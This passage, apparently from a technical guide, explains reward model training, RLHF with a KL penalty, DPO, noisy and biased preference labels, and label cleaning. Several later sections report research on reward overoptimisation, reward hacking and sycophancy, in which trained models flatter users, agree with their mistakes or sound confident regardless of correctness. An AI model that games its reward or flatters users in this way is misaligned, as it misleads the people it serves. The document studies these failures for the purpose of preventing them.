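|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 66% | 0.64 | 65% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 78% | 0.53 | 66% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 92% | 0.32 | 65% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 99% | 0.08 | 64% | 1.13 |

Held-out accuracy hardly changes, so a developer who watched only that column would miss the problem, which shows up clearly in the held-out loss. A model that gave every pair a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and after three passes this model's loss is higher. It still orders most pairs correctly, but it has become far too confident about the ones it gets wrong. When the two rewards differ by 3, a wrongly ordered pair has a loss of 3.05, while a correctly ordered pair has a loss of only 0.05. The model from the first or second pass is the one to keep.

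A reward model can memorise its training data in a single pass if many pairs share the same responses. When an InstructGPT annotator ranked nine responses, each response appeared in eight pairs. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, and the reward model overfitted in one pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each ranking together.

Meta's researchers trained Llama 2's reward models for only one pass over the data because more led to overfitting. But Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models in *RewardBench 2*, and eight of their best eighteen had made two passes. Several of the models trained for more than one pass also worked well for training policies. It makes sense to save a copy after each pass and keep the one with the lowest held-out loss.

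### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Once the reward model works, the policy can train on its own responses to prompts that have no comparisons. The objective to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy being trained is π, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two are. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses that the policy generates. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to generate a response, the term for that response is log 20, or about 3.

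The penalty keeps training stable and keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Responses far from that text can score highly without being good, a problem known as overoptimisation. The weight β varies greatly between projects. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, so a divergence of 20 lowered the reward by only 0.02, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Malik and colleagues used 0.05, so the same divergence would lower the reward by 1.

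The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes at each step. Wang and colleagues used a simpler one, REINFORCE leave-one-out. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, and the algorithm compares each one's reward with the average of the others. If three responses score 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2, the first is 0.9 above the average of the other two, so training makes it more likely. The arbitrary zero point of the rewards doesn't affect these comparisons, because they are only between responses to the same prompt.

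With enough training, the policy would approach the best trade-off between reward and penalty, which has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. Suppose the two responses with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 are the only possible ones, and the starting model writes each half the time. The best policy then writes the first 69% of the time when β = 1, exactly as often as annotators would choose it, and 99.97% of the time when β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore makes the model almost always write a response that annotators only moderately prefer.

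### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from solving that formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the loss for a comparison, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

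L = −log σ(β log[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π(y_c \| x) / π_ref(y_c \| x) | How much more likely the chosen response has become since training began |
| π(y_r \| x) / π_ref(y_r \| x) | The same for the rejected response |
| β | How much a given change in these ratios counts; a smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model |
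| σ | Turns the difference into the predicted chance that an annotator makes this choice |
| −log | Makes the loss small when that chance is high |

The policy's own probabilities thus take the place of a reward, which is why *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes the language model as a "hidden reward model". At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so each response has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the value used for Llama 3, raising the chosen response's predicted chance to 69% requires the logarithm of its ratio to exceed that of the rejected response by 8. The chosen response is then about 3,000 times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was at the start. If both responses have 200 tokens, this requires raising each token's probability by only about 2% in the chosen response and lowering it by about 2% in the rejected one.

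DPO's loss depends only on how likely the chosen response is relative to the rejected one. Training can therefore make both less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor, and some of the lost probability may go to responses that nobody has judged. For Llama 3, Meta's researchers guarded against this by adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.2. They also left formatting markers out of the DPO loss. The same markers appear in both responses, so training pushed their probabilities up and down at once, and they suspect this made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

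### Choosing between the two

DPO suits a team with a fixed set of comparisons between responses like those its own model writes. The policy doesn't have to generate new responses during training. Meta's researchers chose DPO over PPO for Llama 3 because it needed less compute and gave better results, especially on following instructions. If the responses come from elsewhere, a developer can filter out those its model gives a very low probability, as *LLM Post-Training* describes.

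Reinforcement learning suits a team that has many more prompts than comparisons and the expertise to keep training stable. It trains the policy on feedback about its current responses, whereas DPO reuses a fixed set of stored responses.

Direct tests of the two methods have given different results. Malik and colleagues started from Tülu 3's fine-tuned model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. DPO raised this to 60.3, and their best PPO run, with a reward model trained on the same kind of data, did slightly better. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which leave-one-out clearly beat both PPO and DPO. The settings and data seem to matter at least as much as the choice of method, so a team new to preference tuning would do well to start with DPO, which is simpler.

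The methods can also be combined. In each round of Llama 3's training, a reward model trained on all the comparisons so far was used to select the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt for fine-tuning. DPO then trained the model further, mainly on the latest comparisons.

### Why the best-scoring reward model may not train the best policy

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models before training a policy. The first widely used one, RewardBench, became too easy, with top scores above 95%. It also contained unintended clues to the right answer. In its mathematics questions, for example, right and wrong solutions formatted the final answer differently. *RM-Bench* makes such shortcuts less useful by taking a good response, changing as little as one word to make it wrong, and varying the length and formatting of both versions. The hardest questions pair a short correct response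 with a longer or more elaborately formatted wrong one.

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished prompts from real users. The reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Five parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth part has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score all the right answers above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one right answer over another. Leading models scored 20 points or more below their results on the original RewardBench.

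These scores predict a reward model's performance when it only has to pick from finished responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

Scores were a much weaker guide to how well reward models worked in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, and those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest scorers produced much worse policies because they came from a different line of models than the policy or were trained on different kinds of prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce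 worse policies.

Wang and colleagues found that the mismatch can be large. They trained the same starting model separately with each of three reward models and tested the resulting policies on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts.

| Reward model | Score on RM-Bench | Policy's score on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 62.4 |
| Earlier NVIDIA model | 70.7 | 80.7 |
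| Trained on English comparisons | 79.9 | 87.0 |
| Trained on multilingual comparisons | 82.4 | 69.8 |

The reward model with the highest score produced the weakest of the three trained policies. Differences in how the reward models handle response length may partly explain this. When the wrong response was the longer one, the English reward model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual one's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. RM-Bench penalises reward models for favouring long responses. Arena Hard uses an LLM judge that may also favour them, so it could overstate the English policy's lead. Each policy also trained on the prompts from its reward model's data, so the reward model wasn't the only difference between the runs.

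A more general reason for the mismatch is that benchmarks mostly check whether a reward model ranks responses correctly, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between their scores. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 1.2 and 0.4, and another scores them 0.61 and 0.60. Both rank the better response first, but the second gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since it stands in for the quality of the policy, which is itself hard to measure.

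Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself. The most direct test of a reward model is to save copies of the policy during training and have people compare the copies' responses. Bai and colleagues did this and found that the policy improved, but by less than its rewards predicted.

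## Dealing with mistaken and conflicting preference labels

Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B, but annotators click the wrong button a fifth of the time. A label favours A if the annotator prefers A and clicks correctly (0.9 × 0.8), or prefers B and slips (0.1 × 0.2), so A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. If p is the true share and ε is the chance of a flipped label, the recorded share is

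p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins a share p of comparisons has a reward log(p / (1 − p)) higher than its rival's. The reward gap fitted to these labels is therefore 1.05 instead of 2.20. A still gets the higher reward, and would at any flip rate below 50% that is the same for every pair.

| True preference for A | Recorded preference with 20% flips | True reward gap | Fitted reward gap |
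|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Random labeling errors shrink reward gaps most where preferences are strongest. At a 20% flip rate, an answer that everyone prefers gets only 80% of the labels, so the reward gap between two answers can't exceed 1.39, and a dangerous answer may lose only slightly more reward than a clumsy one. Developers can compensate for smaller gaps by weakening the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, but this doesn't restore the gaps' relative sizes.

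Errors also increase the number of labels needed to tell close responses apart. A 60% preference is 10 points from an even split, but if 20% of labels are flipped at random, the difference shrinks to 6 points. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²), so 10,000 noisy comparisons provide about as much information as 3,600 clean ones.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly flipped labels in the 160,800 training pairs of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. The average reward gap halved at a flip rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. But with 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the picks got worse as the flip rate rose, and at 50% they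 were no better than random. Yet every reward model scored its own picks higher as the number of candidates grew.

In a real project, the held-out labels usually contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels, which lowers the measured accuracy. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong, a reward model that orders 85% of pairs correctly appears to score 71%, and a perfect one appears to score 80%.

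### Errors on close pairs

People are more likely to make mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Suppose 12% of all labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, a 60% preference appears as 58%. If they all fall on the hardest 30% of pairs, 40% of the labels on those pairs are wrong, and the same preference appears as 52%. In that case, the reward gap drops from 0.41 to 0.08, and detecting the preference takes 25 times as many labels as it would without errors.

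The easy pairs keep their full gaps in this case, but they matter less as the policy improves and more of its responses are close in quality.

Wu tested an extreme version by flipping every label on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps. This removed nearly all the signal from both reward models, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it. This is probably because a model can learn obvious distinctions from many other pairs, but any particular fine distinction from only a few. The test exaggerates the danger, because people who can't tell two responses apart still choose correctly about half the time.

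*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) has milder evidence in the same direction. Replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average RewardBench score from 84% to 76%. Scores fell more on difficult chat and reasoning questions than on safety questions, where the better response is often easier to recognise.

### How many public labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the errors in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels conflicting with a model's predictions.

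| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | People | 47.8% |

The last two figures probably overstate the errors. Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 items in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its number of training pairs, so they seem to have treated each response separately as good or bad. But a poor response can win its comparison if the other one is worse. Cleanlab may then flag the label even though the annotator chose correctly.

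Other methods give different error rates for HH-RLHF. Wu estimates 10 to 15% from the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators. But 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 25% if both groups are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, and 37% if the researchers are always right. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) describes a manual check of 50 examples in which over 40% of the preferred answers were factually wrong. That is worrying for anyone using those answers as demonstrations, but it doesn't give the share of mistaken comparisons, since the rejected answers may have been wrong too.

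A buyer therefore can't look up a reliable error rate. The best substitute is to have careful experts relabel a random sample without seeing the original choices. With 200 pairs, an estimated error rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Even then, a disagreement between an expert and an annotator doesn't always mean the label is wrong.

### Four causes of disagreement

Imagine annotators comparing two accounts of the Moon landing for a six-year-old. They might disagree for any of these reasons:

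- **Slips.** One annotator misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button, and would correct the answer if asked again.
- **Unclear criteria.** The guidelines don't say whether accuracy or simplicity comes first, so each annotator decides.
- **Different values.** One account mentions that astronauts have died in accidents. Some annotators think a young child should hear this and others don't, however clear the guidelines are.
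- **No preference.** The accounts differ only in the order of two sentences. The annotator doesn't care, but the form requires an answer.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, collected data that can be used to study the last two. They had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible), and recorded each person's background and values. They deliberately included many borderline prompts, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

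People who had more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while male, liberal or more educated annotators tended to give lower ones. These differences are systematic but small. Annotators' traits explained 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. Much of the rest could be values that the questionnaires missed, or noise.

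### Answers without a preference behind them

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite work from 1964 in which people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They argue that training on human feedback has the same problem, especially when annotators judge values.

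Ghafouri and colleagues draw some of their evidence from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as having no preference behind them. In another 14, they thought the annotator had formed a judgement on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. For example, someone gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it can look either balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases to confusion or inattention, and only one to a real but unsettled view. The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so these proportions don't show how often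 people answer without a preference.

For harm judgements, Ghafouri and colleagues used the ratings that Li and colleagues had collected. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided the variation within a theme by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings, and treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency.

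They report that removing the inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points. The details in their paper suggest smaller effects. To get the verdicts, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The published figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 verdicts, or 18.7%. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

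The measure is also questionable because prompts on one theme range from mild to severe. An annotator who distinguishes carefully between them can get a high ratio, while one who rates everything about self-harm at 90 looks perfectly consistent. This could partly explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings.

Comparing two wordings of the same request is a more direct test. On three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one wording of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and the other at 0. The researchers acknowledge that they had only seven pairs of similar prompts, that a single researcher decided which were equivalent, and that others might disagree.

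Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks. Critics could also object that a better statistical model of noise would account for it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that a missing preference needs different treatment from a misread question. They concede that nobody knows how common the problem is in the data used to train deployed models, or whether filtering that data for consistency would produce a better reward model.

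An experiment by Wu gives some independent support. Fifty people on Prolific compared pairs of responses and explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. They didn't object in 91% of these cases. However, the page showed only one response, which made the swap hard to notice, and about a third of the explanations still matched the response the person had chosen. Only 21% clearly described the substitute. The experiment is better evidence that annotators don't report problems than that they had no initial preference.

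### Relabelling, dropping and flipping

Relabelling can correct mistaken preferences, but it helps much more when annotators have better information. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three ways for people to check existing comparisons. Their starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their corrections raised the average to 71.4. Adding guidelines written for each pair raised it to 72.1. When annotators could also use search engines and language models, and had to check facts and run code, it rose to 74.2. In a related test, language models checked the comparisons without human examples, and the average rose by only 0.1 points.

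Checking every pair this way is expensive, so developers often use software to flag suspicious labels, then drop or flip them. Which is better depends on how often the flags are right. The table is based on a hypothetical set of 10,000 comparisons with 2,000 wrong labels, and a filter that flags 2,000 pairs. The last two columns show how many clean comparisons the remaining data are equivalent to, based on the earlier calculation for close responses. Without cleaning, the data are equivalent to 3,600 clean comparisons.

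| Flags that are right | Wrong labels after dropping | Wrong labels after flipping | Worth after dropping | Worth after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 24% | 3,920 | 2,704 |
| 60% | 10% | 16% | 5,120 | 4,624 |
| 90% | 2.5% | 4% | 7,220 | 8,464 |

Flipping the flagged labels keeps more data than dropping those pairs, but it turns every wrongly flagged label into a new error. In this example, flipping beats dropping only when more than about 70% of the flags are right. The calculation also assumes that every pair has a right answer and that the remaining errors are random.

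In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. For each version of the data, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on the preferred responses and then trained it with DPO. The most successful method removed a pair if more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected response higher. The table compares this with flipping the labels of the same pairs, and with using GPT-4o as the only judge. The figures are average scores from a separate reward model and are comparable only within a row.

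| Dataset | No cleaning | Committee, dropped | Committee, flipped | GPT-4o, dropped | GPT-4o, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 | 5.77 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.99 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 | 5.75 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 | 5.30 |

Dropping the pairs that the committee rejected helped on all four datasets, while flipping their labels hurt on three. Across eight training methods, dropping the pairs raised the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of method and dataset. With four other base models, it did so in 11 of 16 cases.

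To see why flipping often failed, Yeh and Li read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the committee had rejected and 50 that it hadn't. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Both responses were usually generic or made up. Flipping the label can't fix such a pair, but dropping the pair removes the kind of item on which annotators are least likely to have a preference.

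Two automated graders, the reward model and GPT-4o, produced all of these results. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses to 200 prompts with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data, and people checked its verdicts on only 50 examples from one dataset. The reward model may favor the same kinds of responses as the committee, which would exaggerate the benefit of dropping pairs. Removing only the pairs that all six committee members rejected lowered the score on three of the four datasets, even though those pairs should be the most clearly wrong. Small differences in this benchmark therefore deserve little weight.

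Flipping has worked elsewhere. In *RLTHF*, flipping the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that its model disagreed with gave better results after DPO than leaving them alone. Yeh and Li also found that flipping the committee's rejects helped on HH-RLHF, but on no other dataset. Liu and colleagues added flipped versions of discarded pairs to 26 million curated ones, and their best reward model's average on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Human-checked labels had guided their filter, so its flags were probably right more often. A developer should have people check perhaps 100 flagged pairs without seeing the labels, and flip only if well over 70% of those labels turn out to be wrong.

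### Correcting the loss

If errors are random, a developer can keep every pair and change the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for DPO with a flip rate of ε:

L_robust = [(1 − ε) × L(chosen, rejected) − ε × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

The second L is the loss the pair would have if its label were reversed. In the earlier example, with a predicted chance of 69%, the loss was 0.37 for a correct label and 1.17 for a reversed one. Setting ε to 0.2 changes these losses to 0.10 and 1.44. When 80% of the labels are correct, they average 0.37, the same as the loss with no label errors.

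The correction depends on knowing the flip rate, which the guide says is typically 5 to 20%, and on that rate being the same for all pairs. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), researchers flipped labels according to response length, so that shorter responses won more often. When at least 20% of labels were flipped, another loss designed for noisy data did worse than ordinary DPO. In Yeh and Li's experiments on uncleaned data, the correction produced lower average scores than ordinary DPO on all four datasets. It improved on all four when they first dropped the pairs the committee rejected.

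*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes using each pair's content to estimate the probability that its label was flipped. This is more realistic, but if each pair has only one label, there is little evidence to distinguish an error from an unusual preference.

### Weighting annotators and keeping the spread of votes

When several annotators label each pair, a developer can give more weight to the reliable ones. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate reliability without knowing the correct answers. The method infers the most likely answer to each comparison from the votes, then estimates how often each annotator agrees with those answers. It uses these estimates to weight the votes, infers the answers again, and repeats until the results settle.

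This can overturn a majority. Suppose three annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A, and two who are right 90% of the time choose B. If they make independent mistakes and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of B are

(0.9 / 0.1)² / (0.6 / 0.4)³ = 24

so B has a 96% chance of being right. Huang and colleagues also reduce the influence of contested pairs on training. A 3–2 vote counts for less than a 5–0 vote, though their formula never reduces a pair's weight below half.

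The method assumes that each comparison has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this as a statistical convenience, not a claim that only one answer is correct. But if people's values differ, and four annotators share a view while the fifth consistently holds another, the method treats the fifth as unreliable and gives that person's votes less and less weight.

A simple way to keep the disagreement is to train on the share of votes. If 60% of annotators choose A, the loss for that pair is

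−0.6 × log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.4 × log σ(r_B − r_A)

The loss is smallest when the gap is 0.41, whereas training on a plain label for A would keep widening the gap. But one number can't represent every kind of disagreement. A prompt that everyone rates 50 for harm has the same average as one that half the annotators rate 0 and the other half 100. To preserve that difference, a model has to predict the whole distribution of ratings, or the ratings of particular people. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual annotators made their predictions significantly more accurate, though still far from perfect.

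### When to keep disagreement

Li and colleagues argue for keeping disagreement because safety systems are most likely to fail on borderline cases. Filtering a dataset for consensus leaves mostly obvious cases. Filtering annotators can also unintentionally favour one side. In the same ratings, the people whom Ghafouri and colleagues classed as consistent were stricter about harm, so keeping only them would make the model stricter too.

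The case for filtering is that some answers don't express any view. If an annotator rates the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, treating those ratings as three opinions adds noise without representing anyone, and a model adapted to that annotator would learn from accidental differences.

Each argument is right about some data, so a developer has to find out which kind of disagreement a project has. That requires asking some of the labelers the same questions again, sometimes reworded, and discussing a sample of the disputed pairs with them.

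| What happens when annotators answer again | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| They correct the answer, or a factual check proves it wrong | Slip | Relabel the pair |
| They stand by their answers, but agree once the guidelines define the criterion | Unclear criteria | Rewrite the guidelines and relabel the affected pairs |
| They stand by their answers and still disagree under clear guidelines | Different values | Keep every vote and model the spread |
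| They change their answers for no reason they can give | No preference | Drop the pair, or the annotator's labels if only one person does this |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. Repeating 5% adds $250 to a job that costs $5,000. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people without a preference can say so the first time they see an item.

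When annotators' values differ, a developer who models the spread of their judgements must still decide whether the deployed model should answer a borderline request or refuse it. If 30% of annotators consider a request harmful, a majority vote means the model answers it. A developer who has kept the individual votes can set a different refusal threshold for self-harm than for edgy jokes, and can publish both.

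## How training magnifies biases in preference labels

Random mistakes by annotators shrink the gap between the rewards for two responses, but the better response usually still gets the higher reward. A bias that annotators share can give the worse response the higher reward, and training then teaches the model to write more responses like it.

Suppose one response is 0.5 reward units worse than another but 200 words longer, and annotators unknowingly add 0.4 units for every extra 100 words. The length adds 0.8 units, so the worse response scores 0.3 units higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators choose it 57% of the time, compared with 38% if they judged quality alone.

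If bias leads each annotator to pick the longer response 57% of the time, collecting more labels only measures that rate more precisely. The margin of error falls from about 10 points with 100 labels to 1 point with 10,000, so the larger sample makes the wrong response a clear winner. Majority votes increase the rate itself, to 64% with five annotators and about 93% with 101. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that majority votes can magnify a bias even if annotators work independently, as long as the bias mostly pushes them the same way.

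### From a small bias to a large change

If padding always lowers quality at the rate in this example, every 100 words of it reduces quality by 0.25 units but raises the learned reward by 0.15.

| Words of padding | Change in quality | Change in learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 600 | −1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1,000 | −2.5 | +1.5 |

Annotators may never have seen a response with 1,000 words of padding, but the reward model extends the preference for longer responses from the ones they did see. Reinforcement learning then samples many responses and makes the highest-scoring ones more likely, so the policy's responses get longer until the KL penalty or a length limit stops the growth.

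Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far training spreads a behaviour that the reward favours. In the simplest case, a response either agrees with a user's mistake or corrects it, and agreeing adds a fixed amount Δ to the reward. The policy with the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty then has

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(Δ/β)

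If the starting model agrees 20% of the time and Δ is 0.3, training raises this to 25% when β = 1 and to 83% when β = 0.1. A model that initially agrees in 1 of every 1,000 responses reaches only about 2%, even with the weaker penalty (β = 0.1). The effect is therefore largest where the starting model sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't.

Real rewards vary from one response to the next. Even if corrections score higher on average, strong optimisation can increase agreement when a few agreeing responses score extremely high.

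### Overoptimisation without biased labels

Reward models also make mistakes of their own, because they learn from a limited number of comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training exploits these mistakes. Using human judgments would have taken too many labels, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels.

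The researchers then optimised a policy against the smaller models' rewards. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed the formula

gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when n is about 150 and falls to 0.66 when n is 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d.

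Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons didn't help, but four times as many comparisons helped a lot.

The fall in the gold reward suggests that the reward model makes larger errors on the unusual responses that strong optimisation favours. If the learned reward were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, harder optimisation would raise the gold reward by less than the learned reward, but would never lower it.

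Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how many comparisons it takes to raise the peak in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model with 70 billion. The highest gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises that square root by only 12%. The pattern held reasonably well even when random noise changed a third of the labels. They also cite work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on comparisons, like DPO.

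In both experiments, the gold model defined quality, so its labels could be noisy but not biased. When human annotators supply the labels, the gold reward corresponds to what they like. If they like padding, a policy can keep scoring higher by their standard while its responses get worse.

### Length and confidence

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the highest-scoring open ones, for such biases. For grade-school mathematics questions, they had a language model write a wrong answer, a right answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the right answer nearly three times as long. The oldest reward model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the right answer when it was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and rejected the right answer more often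 when it was padded. Their training data had been cleaned to remove the preference for long responses, and this seems to have gone too far.

All five reward models also scored confident wording higher. When a right answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, they gave the higher score to the one without that phrase. Training a model with such a reward encourages it to sound certain whether or not it is right.

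### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or go along with their mistakes. According to Shapira and colleagues, a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

Reward models show a similar preference. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model got right on its own, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

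| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (oldest) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

Without the suggestion, every figure in the middle column would be zero. Even the best reward model switched to the user's wrong answer in almost a quarter of cases.

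Shapira and colleagues tested whether a preference for agreement affects a model's behaviour. They wrote prompts in which the user believed something false. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, to ordinary responses. A larger n increased agreement on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and reduced agreement on the others. Optimisation can therefore make a model more honest or more flattering, depending on which responses the reward model favours.

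Annotators may prefer agreement for at least two reasons. A supportive answer can feel kinder, or the annotator may share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest that shared false beliefs are the biggest problem when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as often happens in conversations. They haven't tested this, but a developer could test it cheaply by having other people judge some of the same pairs.

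The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* covers evidence that larger models are more sycophantic. It attributes this to their greater skill at inferring what a user believes rather than to a lack of knowledge, so a more capable model won't necessarily flatter less.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

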